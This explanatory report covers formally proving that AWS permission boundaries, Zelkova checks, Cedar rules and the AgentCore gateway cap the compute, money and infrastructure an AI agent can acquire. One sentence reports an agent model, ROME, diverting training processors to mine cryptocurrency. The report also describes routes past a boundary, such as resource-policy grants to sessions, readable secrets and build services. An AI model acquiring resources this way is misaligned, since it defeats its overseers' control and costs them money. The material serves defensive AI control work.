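# Formally verified permission boundaries as a limit on what AI agents can acquire

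## What is a permission boundary, and what would it have to limit?

A permission boundary is an upper limit on what a user or program may do on a computer system, regardless of what other rules grant it. Administrators of cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet, use these limits so that one careless grant doesn't give access to everything. The limits are also relevant to AI agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools that let them act on other systems, for example by starting machines, running code or placing orders. An agent can also use these tools to gain control of more computing power, money or infrastructure than it had before, which is called resource acquisition.

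Cloud providers write their access rules in a formal language, and a computer can sometimes prove that a property of those rules holds for every possible request, whereas testing checks only some requests. This is called formal verification, and it might provide a limit on AI agents that does not depend on how they behave.

Suppose a laboratory runs a research agent on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The agent may run at most four machines of one type inside one account, at an illustrative $30 an hour each, and it has $500 a month to spend. The laboratory wants to be sure that the agent cannot acquire more than this.

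### Requests, policies and the checkpoint

To start a machine, the agent's software sends AWS a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a request by its principal, action, resource and context. The principal is the identity making the request, in this case a role (an identity that a program takes on for a limited session). The action is "launch a machine", the resource is the machine, and the context includes details such as the caller's network address.

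A policy is a set of rules stating which principals may perform which actions on which resources, under which conditions. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) divides an AWS rule into an effect (allow or deny), the actions, resources and principals the rule covers, and optional conditions. One possible condition tests the machine type, so the laboratory can use a single rule to allow launches of only the approved type.

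AWS refuses any request that no rule allows, unless it comes from the root user, the owner login with full access to the account. This refusal is called an implicit denial. A rule whose effect is "deny" produces an explicit denial, which overrides any rule that allows the request. Either kind of denial is enough to refuse a request when only one policy applies, but they work differently when several apply.

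Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* argued in 1975 for denying access by default. A mistake in a list of what is permitted usually causes a refusal, and the person refused complains, while a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to allow access that nobody notices in normal use.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, called the checkpoint that enforces access rules a reference monitor. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, run on every request, and be small enough for people to analyse and test. Anderson wanted it small because operating systems of the time contained 100,000 instructions or more, much of that code ran with full privileges, and Anderson saw no practical way to validate so much of it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement to check every access complete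 mediation. They also stated the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs.

Both ideas apply to agents, though less easily. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a phone app's developer knows in advance what the app is for, while an agent has only a task in ordinary language. That task may change with the next message, and the privileges the agent needs change with it. They also explain that the checkpoint should sit outside the model because a model that correctly refused 99% of forbidden requests would still leave an attacker the other 1% to search for. The AWS checkpoint is ordinary software that applies fixed rules, and a proof can cover those rules.

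### How AWS combines its policies

Several kinds of policy can apply to one request. An identity policy belongs to a user or role and grants it permissions. A resource policy belongs to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and names the principals that may use it. A company with many accounts can set organisation-wide limits. Service control policies cap what the principals in an account may do, and resource control policies cap what anyone may do to the resources in it. A session policy narrows the permissions of one temporary session. An AWS permissions boundary is a policy that an administrator attaches to a single user or role to cap what its identity policies can grant.

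AWS (2025) documents the order in which its enforcement code goes through them:

1. It looks for an explicit denial in every applicable policy. One is enough to refuse the request.
2. It checks the resource control policies, and refuses if they exist and do not allow the action.
3. It does the same with the service control policies.
4. It reads the resource policy. Within one account, a grant made directly to the calling user or session can settle the matter here in the caller's favour.
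5. It reads the identity policies, and refuses if none allows the action.
6. It reads the permissions boundary, if there is one, and refuses if the boundary does not allow the action.
7. For a session, it checks the session policy, if someone supplied one.

A boundary grants nothing by itself. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* has the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary allows three services: storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her only identity policy allows her to create new users. She can do nothing at all, since no action appears in both. In symbols:

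effective permissions = granted ∩ boundary

where each term is a set of requests and ∩ keeps what the two sets share. Suppose someone at the laboratory, in a hurry, gives the research agent's role an identity policy that allows every action on machines, storage and user accounts. If the boundary allows only launching and stopping machines of the approved type and using one storage bucket, the agent gets only those. The careless grant does no harm as long as the boundary stays in place.

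### Grants that the boundary does not cut off

The formula describes identity policies. Resource policies follow other rules, and AWS documents several same-account cases in which a resource policy's grant takes effect even though the boundary omits the action, as long as the boundary doesn't explicitly deny it.

| Whom the resource policy names | Does an implicit denial in the boundary block the grant? |
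|---|---|
| A user | No |
| A role | Yes |
| One particular session of a role | No |
| Everyone, narrowed to a role by a condition on the caller's identity | No |
| A federated session (temporary credentials that a user has requested) | No |
| The user who requested the federated session | Yes |

A program that uses a role makes its requests as a session of that role, so the research agent always acts as a session. The boundary still applies if a bucket's policy names the role, but not if the policy names the session or opens the bucket to everyone and then filters by the role's name.

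Leaving session policies aside, the rules for ordinary resources in one account come to this:

effective = organisation limits ∩ [(boundary ∩ (identity grants ∪ grants to the role)) ∪ direct grants] − explicit denials

Here ∪ means the union of two sets, and "direct grants" are those in the rows marked "No". The boundary does not limit these grants, but organisation-wide limits and explicit denials still apply to them. Some services are stricter than the formula. For example, the policy that controls who may take on a role must itself allow the caller; an identity policy alone is not enough.

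AWS illustrates the gap with a user called Nikhil. His boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs, so a resource policy that lets him write to the bucket has no effect. The boundary has no rule about Secrets Manager, the AWS store for passwords and keys. Nikhil can still read a stored secret if the secret's own policy allows him to, even though nothing in his boundary permits it. For an agent, this could be a serious leak, because the secret might be the key to an account with another cloud provider, where the laboratory's AWS policies don't apply.

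An administrator can close the gap by explicitly denying the actions the boundary omits, for example with one rule that denies every action outside a short list. Without such a rule, a proof must cover every resource policy in the account as well as the identity policy and the boundary, because resource policies can also grant access.

A permissions boundary can also block access that a policy appears to allow. A resource policy can use the NotPrincipal element to deny access to everyone except certain named principals. AWS warns that such a rule always denies a user or role that has a permissions boundary, even if the rule names it as an exception. This is safer than granting unintended access, but Barnett and colleagues found that AWS's documentation had not fully covered the interaction when they tested it against the real engine. AWS added the warning afterwards.

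### Permission and authority

Everything so far concerns permissions, the actions a principal may itself request, but the laboratory cares about effects. Miller and Shapiro separated the two in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) with an example. Alice may read a file that Bob may not, but she may also talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob still has no permission to read the file, yet he knows what is in it, and nobody has broken a rule. Miller and Shapiro say that Bob has the authority to read it. They use "authority" to cover every effect a program can bring about, directly or through permitted dealings with other programs.

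The research agent could be in Bob's position. Its boundary rules out large machines, but it may submit jobs to a build service in the same account, which starts a large machine for every job. Both permission checks are correct, because the agent may submit the job and the build service may launch the machine. Yet the agent ends up running its code on a large machine.

AWS's documentation gives a similar example. An administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create new users, but a boundary denies him any use of storage. The users he creates may still use storage, and he can set up their login credentials, so AWS notes that María is in effect trusting him with storage too.

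This makes least privilege ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro remark that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. Least authority is what matters for resource acquisition, and it is much harder to check, because Bob's authority depends on what Alice does as well as on the permissions the configuration gives him. Miller and Shapiro's own answer relies on capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and carry the right to use it. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms, with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it could eventually do.

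### Compute, money and infrastructure

What an agent might acquire falls roughly into three kinds, and access policies do not govern them equally well.

Computing power is the resource best suited to a permission boundary, because on a cloud service someone has to request each new machine and a policy decides whether to allow it. The total number of machines is normally limited by a quota that the provider sets for the whole account. But an agent can also put machines it already has to a new use without making a launch request, as ROME, an experimental agent model, did when it diverted processors from its own training run to mine cryptocurrency.

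Access policies mostly don't control how much money an agent spends or receives. The provider charges for machines by the hour and sends the bill later, and spending is limited by a budget alert, a card limit or a person who approves payments. The research agent's four machines cost $120 an hour, so they would use up its monthly allowance in four hours and ten minutes. Its permissions would still allow it to launch all four and leave them running for a 30-day month, which would cost $86,400, more than 170 times the allowance. Money coming in is even harder for the laboratory to control, because an outsider could pay the agent for work without the payment going through the AWS account.

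Infrastructure means lasting things that make further acquisition easier, such as user accounts, access keys, domain names and copies of software stored elsewhere. Permissions over identities and networks govern these inside the cloud account. Outside it, the only limit may be whatever identity and payment checks another company makes at sign-up.

### The question to be settled

Which statements of the form "this agent can never obtain more than X" have been proved, and under what assumptions?

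The laboratory might want any of these:

- Under today's policies, AWS will refuse every request from the agent's role to launch a machine of another type.
- No sequence of steps open to the agent leads to a state in which AWS would accept such a request.
- The agent never has more than four machines working for it, whoever launched them.
- The agent never causes more than $500 of spending in a month.

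Only the first statement is purely about a fixed set of policies. Establishing the second requires tracking how the policies can change. The third concerns authority, so it depends on every other program the agent can reach. The fourth also depends on prices and running time, which do not appear in a rule that allows a launch.

Showing that an agent can never gain a permission requires an analysis whose "no" is reliable. Miller and Shapiro observe that nobody can in general predict whether a program will someday gain a permission, but that a cautious analysis can return either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The most cautious version looks only at the arrangement of permissions and treats every program as hostile. That suits an agent whose actions are unpredictable, though it will return "maybe" for many harmless arrangements. An analyst can get a firm "no" more often by also considering how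 certain programs behave. If the analysis relies on the build service rejecting jobs from the agent, for example, the proof holds only while the service does so.

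## How can a computer prove that a policy never exceeds a limit?

The laboratory wants to be sure that, under today's policies, AWS will refuse every request from the laboratory's agent to launch an unapproved type of machine. Testing can't cover every request, since the caller's network address alone can take 2^128 values. A proof works on the logic of the policy instead of individual requests.

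*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, the tool AWS built to prove that a policy stays within a limit. Until then, some customers had searched their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that opens a resource to everyone. Others had tried to list every possible request and found that there were too many. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables, such as strings or numbers, make the formula true.

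### The implication check

The formula has variables for the request's principal, action, resource and context. A rule matches a request if the principal, action and resource each fit one of the values the rule lists, and all of the rule's conditions hold. The whole policy then becomes

policy = (some allow rule matches) ∧ ¬(some deny rule matches)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The order of the rules makes no difference.

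Suppose the provider sells machines of types g-small, g-medium and g-large, and the laboratory approves only g-small. The policy on the agent's role has two rules. One allows launching any type that matches "g-*", where * stands for any run of characters, and the other denies launching "g-large". Write *a* for the action and *t* for the machine type, and leave out everything that stays the same. The policy is

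P = (a = launch ∧ t starts with "g-") ∧ ¬(a = launch ∧ t = "g-large")

The laboratory writes its limit as a second policy in the same language:

L = (a = launch ∧ t = "g-small")

AWS never enforces this second policy, which is there only for comparison. The agent's policy stays within the limit if every request that makes P true also makes L true. Logicians write this as P ⇒ L, "P implies L". The solver checks it by looking for an exception, a request that makes P true and L false. Such a request must satisfy

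a = launch ∧ t starts with "g-" ∧ t ≠ "g-large" ∧ t ≠ "g-small"

and t = "g-medium" does. The solver returns it, and the laboratory now knows that its policy breaks the limit and has an example of how. If no values had satisfied the formula, the solver would have reported that too, and this report is the proof: no request exists that the policy allows and the limit forbids.

The laboratory might then add a rule that denies "g-medium". The solver would return another string, perhaps "g-huge" or "g-7", because the formula doesn't contain a list of the machines on sale. This result matters even if no g-huge exists today, because the provider could start selling one next year and the policy would let the agent launch it. If the laboratory instead changes the allow rule from "g-*" to "g-small", the check succeeds at once and also covers types that don't exist yet. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the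 same advantage in listing what is permitted.

The check can also test a lower limit. Swapping the two policies shows whether the agent can still launch everything it needs. In 2018, Zelkova reported only how two policies compared. Backes and colleagues planned to also show users a request that breaks the limit, as newer tools do.

### Getting the limit right

The research agent also uses a storage bucket. A request to read from the bucket satisfies the agent's policy but not L, so the check would fail for a reason the laboratory doesn't care about. Backes and colleagues address this problem with the example of a university that wants exam files to be read only from its own network. Their limit has one rule that allows reading from that network and another that allows every action other than reading. The laboratory can similarly write L to allow launches of g-small and every action that isn't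 a launch. The check then covers only launches, not other ways the agent might get a machine.

Missing information is a more treacherous problem. A condition can test only what a request contains, and some of AWS's operators count as satisfied when the value is missing. Backes and colleagues give the example of a message queue that should accept messages only from one named source. One version of its policy uses the operator ArnEquals, which enforces this restriction. Another version adds the prefix ForAllValues to the operator, so the condition checks the source only if the request names one. A request that names no source passes, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova correctly classes the first policy as closed and the second as open to the world.

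The policy language can compare numbers but has no arithmetic. This keeps the formulas manageable but also means no rule can add up what the agent has spent.

### Hard in theory, fast in practice

Wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and every known method for solving them can take exponentially long on some inputs.

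A program compares a string with a pattern by reading the string from left to right and tracking how far through the pattern it has got. To find out whether any string matches several patterns but none of several others, it has to consider every combination of positions it could reach in those patterns. Ten patterns with 20 positions each can have 20^10 combinations, or about ten trillion. Storing one combination takes little memory, but going through them all could take a very long time.

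Real policies seldom come near this. If a pattern has at most two * wildcards, Zelkova can usually replace it with simpler tests, so "cs2*/Exam*" becomes "starts with cs2 and contains /Exam". The string "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc" but doesn't match "ab*bc", so the translation has to exclude such strings. Patterns with more wildcards, or with the ? that stands for exactly one character, need full regular expressions, which the standard solvers sometimes couldn't solve. For example, no string matches "ab*b*b*b" but not "a*b*b*b", yet neither of the two solvers AWS used could determine this. AWS therefore wrote an extra solver for such cases.

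Zelkova runs its solvers side by side and uses the first answer. In a million randomly chosen checks where the solvers proved that no offending request existed, Backes and colleagues found that the extra solver was never the fastest. In their experience, the simple string tests were always enough to rule the request out. When an offending request did exist, the extra solver was fastest 525 times in a million, often on checks the others would never have finished. Overall, Zelkova answered 99% of a million policy questions in under 160 milliseconds.

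The checker returns "unknown" if every solver runs out of time or if the policy contains something it can't handle. The laboratory should treat that result as a failed check, because it doesn't prove that the policy stays within the limit.

### Why the policies must go into one formula

The check described so far covers a single policy, but AWS combines several policies to decide each request. Barnett and colleagues use an example to show why analysing each policy separately and then combining the answers fails.

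A role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a storage bucket called Photo in account 222. Access between accounts requires permission from both. The bucket's policy must allow either Ace or account 111, and a policy in account 111 must give Ace permission.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo's policy | Allows account 111 | None | Allows account 111 |
| Ace's policy | None | Allows reading Photo | Allows reading Photo |
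| Does Photo's policy, analysed alone, allow Ace? | No | No | No |
| Does Ace's policy, analysed alone, allow it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What AWS decides | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

No rule for combining the two separate answers can predict AWS's decision in every case, because cases B and C both have the answers "no" and "yes", but AWS refuses the request in B and allows it in C. Requiring both answers to be "yes" gives the right result for cases A and B but the wrong one for C. That error is dangerous because the analysis would rule out access that AWS grants.

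The separate answers leave out delegation. In case C the bucket's owner has trusted account 111 as a whole, and account 111 has passed its access on to Ace. Barnett and colleagues capture this by putting a further question to the bucket's policy, this time with the account as the principal. As long as no policy explicitly denies the request, the rule is:

allowed = Ace's policy allows Ace ∧ (Photo's policy allows Ace ∨ Photo's policy allows account 111)

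where ∨ means "or". Their tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, builds one formula of this kind from a whole set of policies, using Zelkova for each individual policy inside it. The implication check can then compare the laboratory's limit with the agent's effective permissions, including any grants from resource policies that its permissions boundary fails to stop.

A proof about this formula is useful only if the formula matches what AWS's engine does. Barnett and colleagues tested this by comparing three programs: their model, the engine itself, and a third program that they wrote by following AWS's public documentation exactly. Random policies and requests would mostly have been meaningless, so the researchers generated about 1,500 cases by combining the different policy types, with each policy allowing the request, explicitly denying it or not mentioning it. The model and the engine gave the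 same answer in every case. The program based on the documentation gave wrong answers in two unusual kinds of case, one of them the clash between NotPrincipal and permissions boundaries.

This test is good evidence but not a proof. The cases cover different ways of combining policies but not the many ways of writing each one, and for those Barnett and colleagues rely on Zelkova's years of use. The result about the documentation is perhaps the more practical lesson, because an administrator who had read the manual carefully and reasoned correctly from it would still have got some requests wrong.

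The larger formulas make the tool slightly slower. It answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds, with a median of 182 milliseconds. An Amazon security team had already written its own code to merge policies before sending them to Zelkova. On 3,819 of that team's requests, the new tool gave the same answers and took about a tenth of a second longer on average. In 2025 the tool was an internal AWS service handling about two million requests a week. One of its uses was to check proposed changes to organisation-wide limits before they took effect.

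### Cedar, a language designed for proofs

Zelkova was built to analyse an AWS policy language that had grown with customers' needs. Cedar is a newer AWS language for applications that need their own access rules, and its designers chose its features so that a solver could analyse them. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes these choices. A rule starts with "permit" or "forbid", which work like "allow" and "deny" in the older language. Rules can't contain general loops or change anything when they run, so each one amounts to a single logical expression. The translation into formulas relies on a schema, which declares what kinds of user, resource and action exist and what information each carries.

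Cedar lets a team belong to another team, but never in a circle. A solver that lacks this fact may raise a false alarm about a request that would go through only if teams A and B each belonged to the other. Cutler and colleagues add the fact only for the users, teams and resources that the rules' expressions refer to, and they prove that this is enough. Adding a formula about all possible teams would make the problem undecidable, which means that no method is certain to finish.

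The resulting translation is sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that when the analysis reports that a limit holds, it holds for every request. Completeness means that every violation it reports is real, and decidability means that there is always an answer for the solver to find. According to Cutler and colleagues, no earlier authorisation language had all three. In their examples, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. They first proved soundness and completeness on paper. When AWS released the analysis tools as open source, it announced in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* that it had since proved both with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

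*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that when a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule when deciding the request. For example, if a rule forbids launching machines above a certain price and a request arrives with no price in it, the rule causes an error, and a permit rule elsewhere may let the request through. Cedar's validator catches nearly all such errors beforehand by comparing the rules with the schema, so a laboratory that relies on forbid rules shouldn't treat validation as optional.

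### Checking the rules for an agent's tools

AWS uses Cedar to control AI agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that stands between an agent and its tools, refuses every tool call by default, and allows only those that the Cedar rules permit. When someone attaches rules to the gateway, a tool called Cedar Analysis examines them as a set and rejects them if it finds certain faults. The examples come from an online shop's customer-service agent:

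- A rule permits refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" *and* "Platinum". No customer has both, so the rule never permits anything. Its author meant "or".
- A rule permits bulk discounts if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100. Every order qualifies.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The permit has no effect.

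Cedar Analysis also compares an old set of rules with a new one, action by action. The new rules can be equivalent to the old, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each set allows something the other doesn't. AWS's example is a rule that permits bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition, making the exception "unless the order includes limited-edition products *and* is for more than 200 items". This loosens the rule, though it may look like tightening, because it narrows the exception. The rule now permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which it used to refuse. Cedar Analysis reports "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds.

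A hurried colleague could easily make the same mistake with the research agent's rules. The rules might permit launches unless the machine has a graphics processor, and the colleague might add "and costs more than $30 an hour" to the exception.

Comparing new rules with old ones doesn't require stating the limit separately, because the old rules take its place. Checks for contradictions don't require a stated limit either, because a rule that permits everything or nothing is almost always a mistake. But rules can pass all these checks and still permit far too much. For example, if the old rules let the agent launch g-large, an equivalent new version does too.

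### When a language model writes the rules

Organisations increasingly have language models write such rules from ordinary English, and it is easy to overestimate what the proofs cover. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model turn an agent's instructions into Cedar rules. Cedar's tools checked the rules for errors, contradictions and rules with no effect. A second language model judged whether the rules matched the instructions, but nobody proved that they did. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of agents working on medical records. The rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent doing ordinary tasks with the benchmark's default tools tried to write to a record. Many of those runs broke the written policy, which for example required confirmation before any write. But the results don't show whether an agent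 could have done useful work under these rules, and the checks for contradictions can't show it either.

A stronger method makes the model work towards a fixed limit. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) build "ceilings" that a policy must never exceed and "floors" that it must at least allow, both written in Cedar. The system calculates them from small pieces that a reviewer, either a person or another model, has approved. A language model, which can't change the ceilings, then writes the policy, and a solver checks it. If the policy exceeds a ceiling, the model gets an example of a request that the policy allows but the ceiling forbids, with an instruction to tighten the rules.

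The AutoCedar team had independently written correct policies for 200 cases. The system's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the team's in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly.

One of their examples shows how the solver can miss an error. A musician wants members of her band to be able to download an unreleased album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", the rule lets members of any band download it. The ceiling uses the same schema and contains the same mistake, so the solver finds nothing wrong. Only a person or model reading the schema can catch it. For the research agent, the equivalent mistake would be to record machines as "approved" without recording for which project.

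### Summarising and counting what a policy allows

Writing a limit takes some skill, and many administrators would rather read a summary of what their policy allows and judge for themselves. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to produce this summary, which runs in the AWS service IAM Access Analyzer.

Take their example of a policy with three rules. Requests from network A or network B are allowed. Requests from organisation 2 are allowed. Requests from network B are denied unless they come from organisation 1. The summary is a list of three findings:

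- the request comes from network A;
- the request comes from organisation 2;
- the request comes from network B and organisation 1.

The method starts from the broadest description, "any network, any organisation", and uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows some request that no narrower description covers. Here it doesn't, because the policy denies requests from an unknown network and an unknown organisation. The method therefore splits the description into four: network A, network B, organisation 1 and organisation 2. "Network A" passes the test because the policy allows requests from that network even when the organisation is unknown. "Organisation 2" also passes. The other two fail, which leaves only "network B and organisation 1" to check, and that combination passes.

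The findings cover every request that the policy allows, so an administrator who accepts each finding can accept the whole policy. They may also cover a few requests that the policy denies. For example, "Organisation 2" includes requests from network B, which are denied. Backes, Berrueco and their co-authors chose this because a list without exceptions is easier to read. They tried the method on 165 of the more complicated policies in real use, with a median length of 91 lines. For 64% of these, the number of findings was at most a fifth of the number of descriptions the method could have had to consider.

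Other researchers count the requests a policy allows. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) defines this number as the policy's permissiveness. To compare two policies, an analyst counts the requests that only the first allows and those that only the second allows. A research tool called Quacky does this by turning the policies into formulas and passing them to another program. That program builds an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the allowed strings, and counts the paths through it. Since strings can be any length, the count needs a maximum length.

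Unlike a bare "no", a count gives a sense of how far a policy exceeds its limit, but it is a poor measure of danger. The research agent's original policy allows every type that starts with "g-" except g-large. That includes over six quadrillion strings of up to ten printable characters, but only two of them are machine types the provider sells. Counting works better when every value is real, as with the network addresses that Zelkova counts. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that one of Zelkova's tests for a "public" policy is whether it admits more than a set number of addresses. This check took less than three seconds for 99.999% of the policies they evaluated.

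Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, combined counting with summaries. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, uses Quacky to compute an exact pattern for the resources a policy allows. For one short policy about music files, this pattern was over 4,000 characters long. A language model then proposes a simpler pattern, and the tool counts how many strings the two have in common. If the overlap is too small, it shows the exact pattern instead. The result suits a human reader, but it can't replace the implication check, because two patterns may agree on 99% of strings and still differ on the machine type the agent wants.

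### Are such proofs necessary?

Some practitioners doubt that such proofs are needed. In the conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, Kaushik (2022) described building a simplified version of Zelkova and concluded that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". If the agent's only policy is one line that allows launching g-small, anybody can read it, and a solver adds nothing. Kaushik also pointed out that a proof is only as good as the limit somebody has written down, and that broad limits are awkward to express as policies. The laboratory, for example, needed an extra rule for "everything that isn't a launch".

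Policies become hard to read sooner than people expect. Many customers checked theirs with pattern searches, which Backes and colleagues call unsound because they ignore part of what the policy language means. A search for wildcards, for example, would not flag the word ForAllValues. In the PolicySummarizer user study, participants judged policy changes correctly only 39% of the time on the hardest task when they read the raw policies, and 93% of the time with the tool's summaries. Language models aren't yet reliable at this either. The same researchers gave reasoning models from 2025 a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The models predicted the outcome correctly for 59% to 68% of the requests, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better, but a good prediction still leaves some requests unchecked, and an agent can try a great many requests.

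Kaushik's point about the limit is harder to answer, and the AutoCedar example of the band members supports it. It helps that a limit can be much shorter than the policies it constrains. Policies in the 2020 study were up to 810 lines long, and different people edit the many policies in an account. The laboratory's limit on machine types takes two rules. A person can check those rules by reading them, and the solver can check that hundreds of lines of policy stay within them.

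## Does the enforcing software work as proved, and does it see every request?

The solver's proof is about a policy, which is only text. The agent's request for a g-medium has to reach a program at AWS, and that program has to read the policy and refuse the request. Either step can fail even if the proof is correct.

### How AWS rebuilt its engine

Until 2024, AWS used a Java program that had been in service for over a decade to decide whether to allow each request. It handled a billion requests a second for more than 200 services, so a small mistake in an update could have locked customers out or given unauthorized users access. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon replaced it with an engine whose code has been proved to match a written specification. The work took four years. About a third of the effort went into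 the specification, the code and the proofs, a third into a compiler, and a third into testing.

The team first considered verifying the existing Java program, but the tools of the time couldn't analyze how it handled errors and changing data. So they wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each piece of code must do and an SMT solver helps prove that it does so for every input. A compiler then turns the Dafny code into Java.

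The core of the specification sets out AWS's rules for explicit and implicit denial in a few lines. The team proved 52 statements about the specification, including that a denial always overrides a permission and that two stars in a row in a pattern mean the same as one.

Wildcards show how the specification and the working code differ. The specification compares a pattern with a text one character at a time. If the pattern starts with an ordinary character, the text must start with the same one before the comparison moves on. If the pattern starts with *, the comparison can either drop the star or keep it and let it absorb one character of the text. With "g-*" and "g-small", the first two characters agree and the star absorbs the other five. This specification is easy to read but can take exponentially long to run, because every star doubles the options. The working code uses a loop whose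 running time grows only with the square of the length. Of its 220 lines, 111 exist only to help the proof and disappear when the code is compiled. Dafny proves that both versions give the same answer for every pattern and every text.

No proof could show that the specification described the engine customers already relied on, so the team ran the specification itself and compared its answers with the old engine's. Early tests on generated requests found 13 differences. The new engine then evaluated live requests alongside the old one throughout 2023, but only the old engine's answers took effect. AWS started with 0.1% of requests and worked up to all of them.

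This turned up seven more mismatches. Chakarov and colleagues traced all of them to errors in the specification, which the code had provably followed, and none to the proofs or tools. For example, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to keep the proofs simple, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread around the world. The old engine did count milliseconds, so the two engines occasionally reached different decisions.

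The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, which is about twelve days of traffic at a billion a second. AWS launched it in early 2024 and kept the old engine running in the background for another month. It found no differences, so it switched the old engine off. The new engine is about three times as fast, partly because programmers can try an optimisation and prove that it changes no decision.

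For an AI agent, the tests and the proof support each other. Live traffic comes mostly from customers who aren't trying to break the engine, so those 10^15 requests may not include a strange one that an agent puts together. The proof covers strange requests too, provided that the specification treats them correctly.

Some parts remain unproved. The team checked the compiler by running it on random programs and comparing the results with those of Dafny's standard compiler, which exposed several bugs. They also made it produce readable Java so that engineers who knew the old engine could review the result. The proofs assume that about 1,500 lines describing Java's standard libraries are accurate. Chakarov and colleagues present a function that evaluates a request against a single list of policies. They don't discuss how AWS combines a permissions boundary with identity policies, so the laboratory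 still relies on the tests by Barnett and colleagues for that step.

The proofs also need maintenance. At one stage, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to that proof. These failures delayed releases by up to 14 days, and the team had to rewrite the most fragile proofs.

### Cedar pairs a proved model with tested code

AWS took a different approach with Cedar, the rule language it uses to control agents' tools. *How We Built Cedar* describes two versions of the engine. The developers prove theorems about a 1,673-line model written in Lean, but customers run the production version, almost 15,700 lines of Rust code, which has no such proof.

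The theorems show that the model refuses any request that no rule permits, that a "forbid" rule always overrides a rule that permits, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that every evaluation ends. To test whether the production code behaves like the model, the developers generate millions of random rules and requests every day and check that both give the same answer.

Useful random tests are hard to produce. If a program generates rules and requests independently, they rarely refer to the same users or resources, so the tests mostly exercise error-handling code. The developers therefore generate a schema first, then users and resources that fit it, and then rules and requests about those. Even so, in a typical run 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". Adding another generator reduced this to 9.7%.

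Attempts to prove theorems revealed four bugs in Cedar's validator, and testing revealed 21 in various components. In one of these bugs, the production code accepted network addresses containing octal (base-eight) numbers, while the formal model rejected them. A rule about network addresses can cover the wrong machines if two programs read the same address differently.

*How We Built Cedar* also lists nine bugs that the testing missed, all since fixed. The most worrying one for access control affected the "in" operation, which decides whether a user belongs to a group. The production code implemented it incorrectly, and the generators never produced an input that exposed the error. Other bugs were in the parser, which reads the text of the rules. The parser has no model to compare against, and the generators produced only well-formed rules, so nobody had tested how it handled certain malformed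 ones.

Chakarov and colleagues argue that their method gives more assurance, since a compiler produces the AWS engine's Java from proved code while people write Cedar's Rust by hand. The Cedar developers considered running their Lean code in production but decided against it because few programmers know Lean and the C code it compiles to would be hard to debug. If a solver proves that the research agent's Cedar rules stay within a limit, the proof applies to Cedar as the formal model defines it, and tests are the only evidence that the production code matches that model.

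### The AgentCore gateway

The main product that applies such rules to AI agents is the gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. AWS announced the general release of the gateway's rule checking in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*).

To use a tool, the research agent's model produces the tool's name and arguments, such as a machine type. The software around the model sends these to the gateway using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The gateway passes the caller's identity, the tool and the arguments to the rule engine. If the rule engine permits the call, the gateway forwards it to the tool. Otherwise the agent gets an error message, and the tool never receives the call.

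AWS points out that rules can use information from two sources, which deserve different degrees of trust. The caller's identity comes from a signed token, which the model can't alter. The arguments come from the model, so they could be anything, and the rules have to restrict them. For example, the laboratory could permit its launch tool only when the machine type is "g-small". The rules would then refuse a request for "g-medium" no matter how many times the model sent it.

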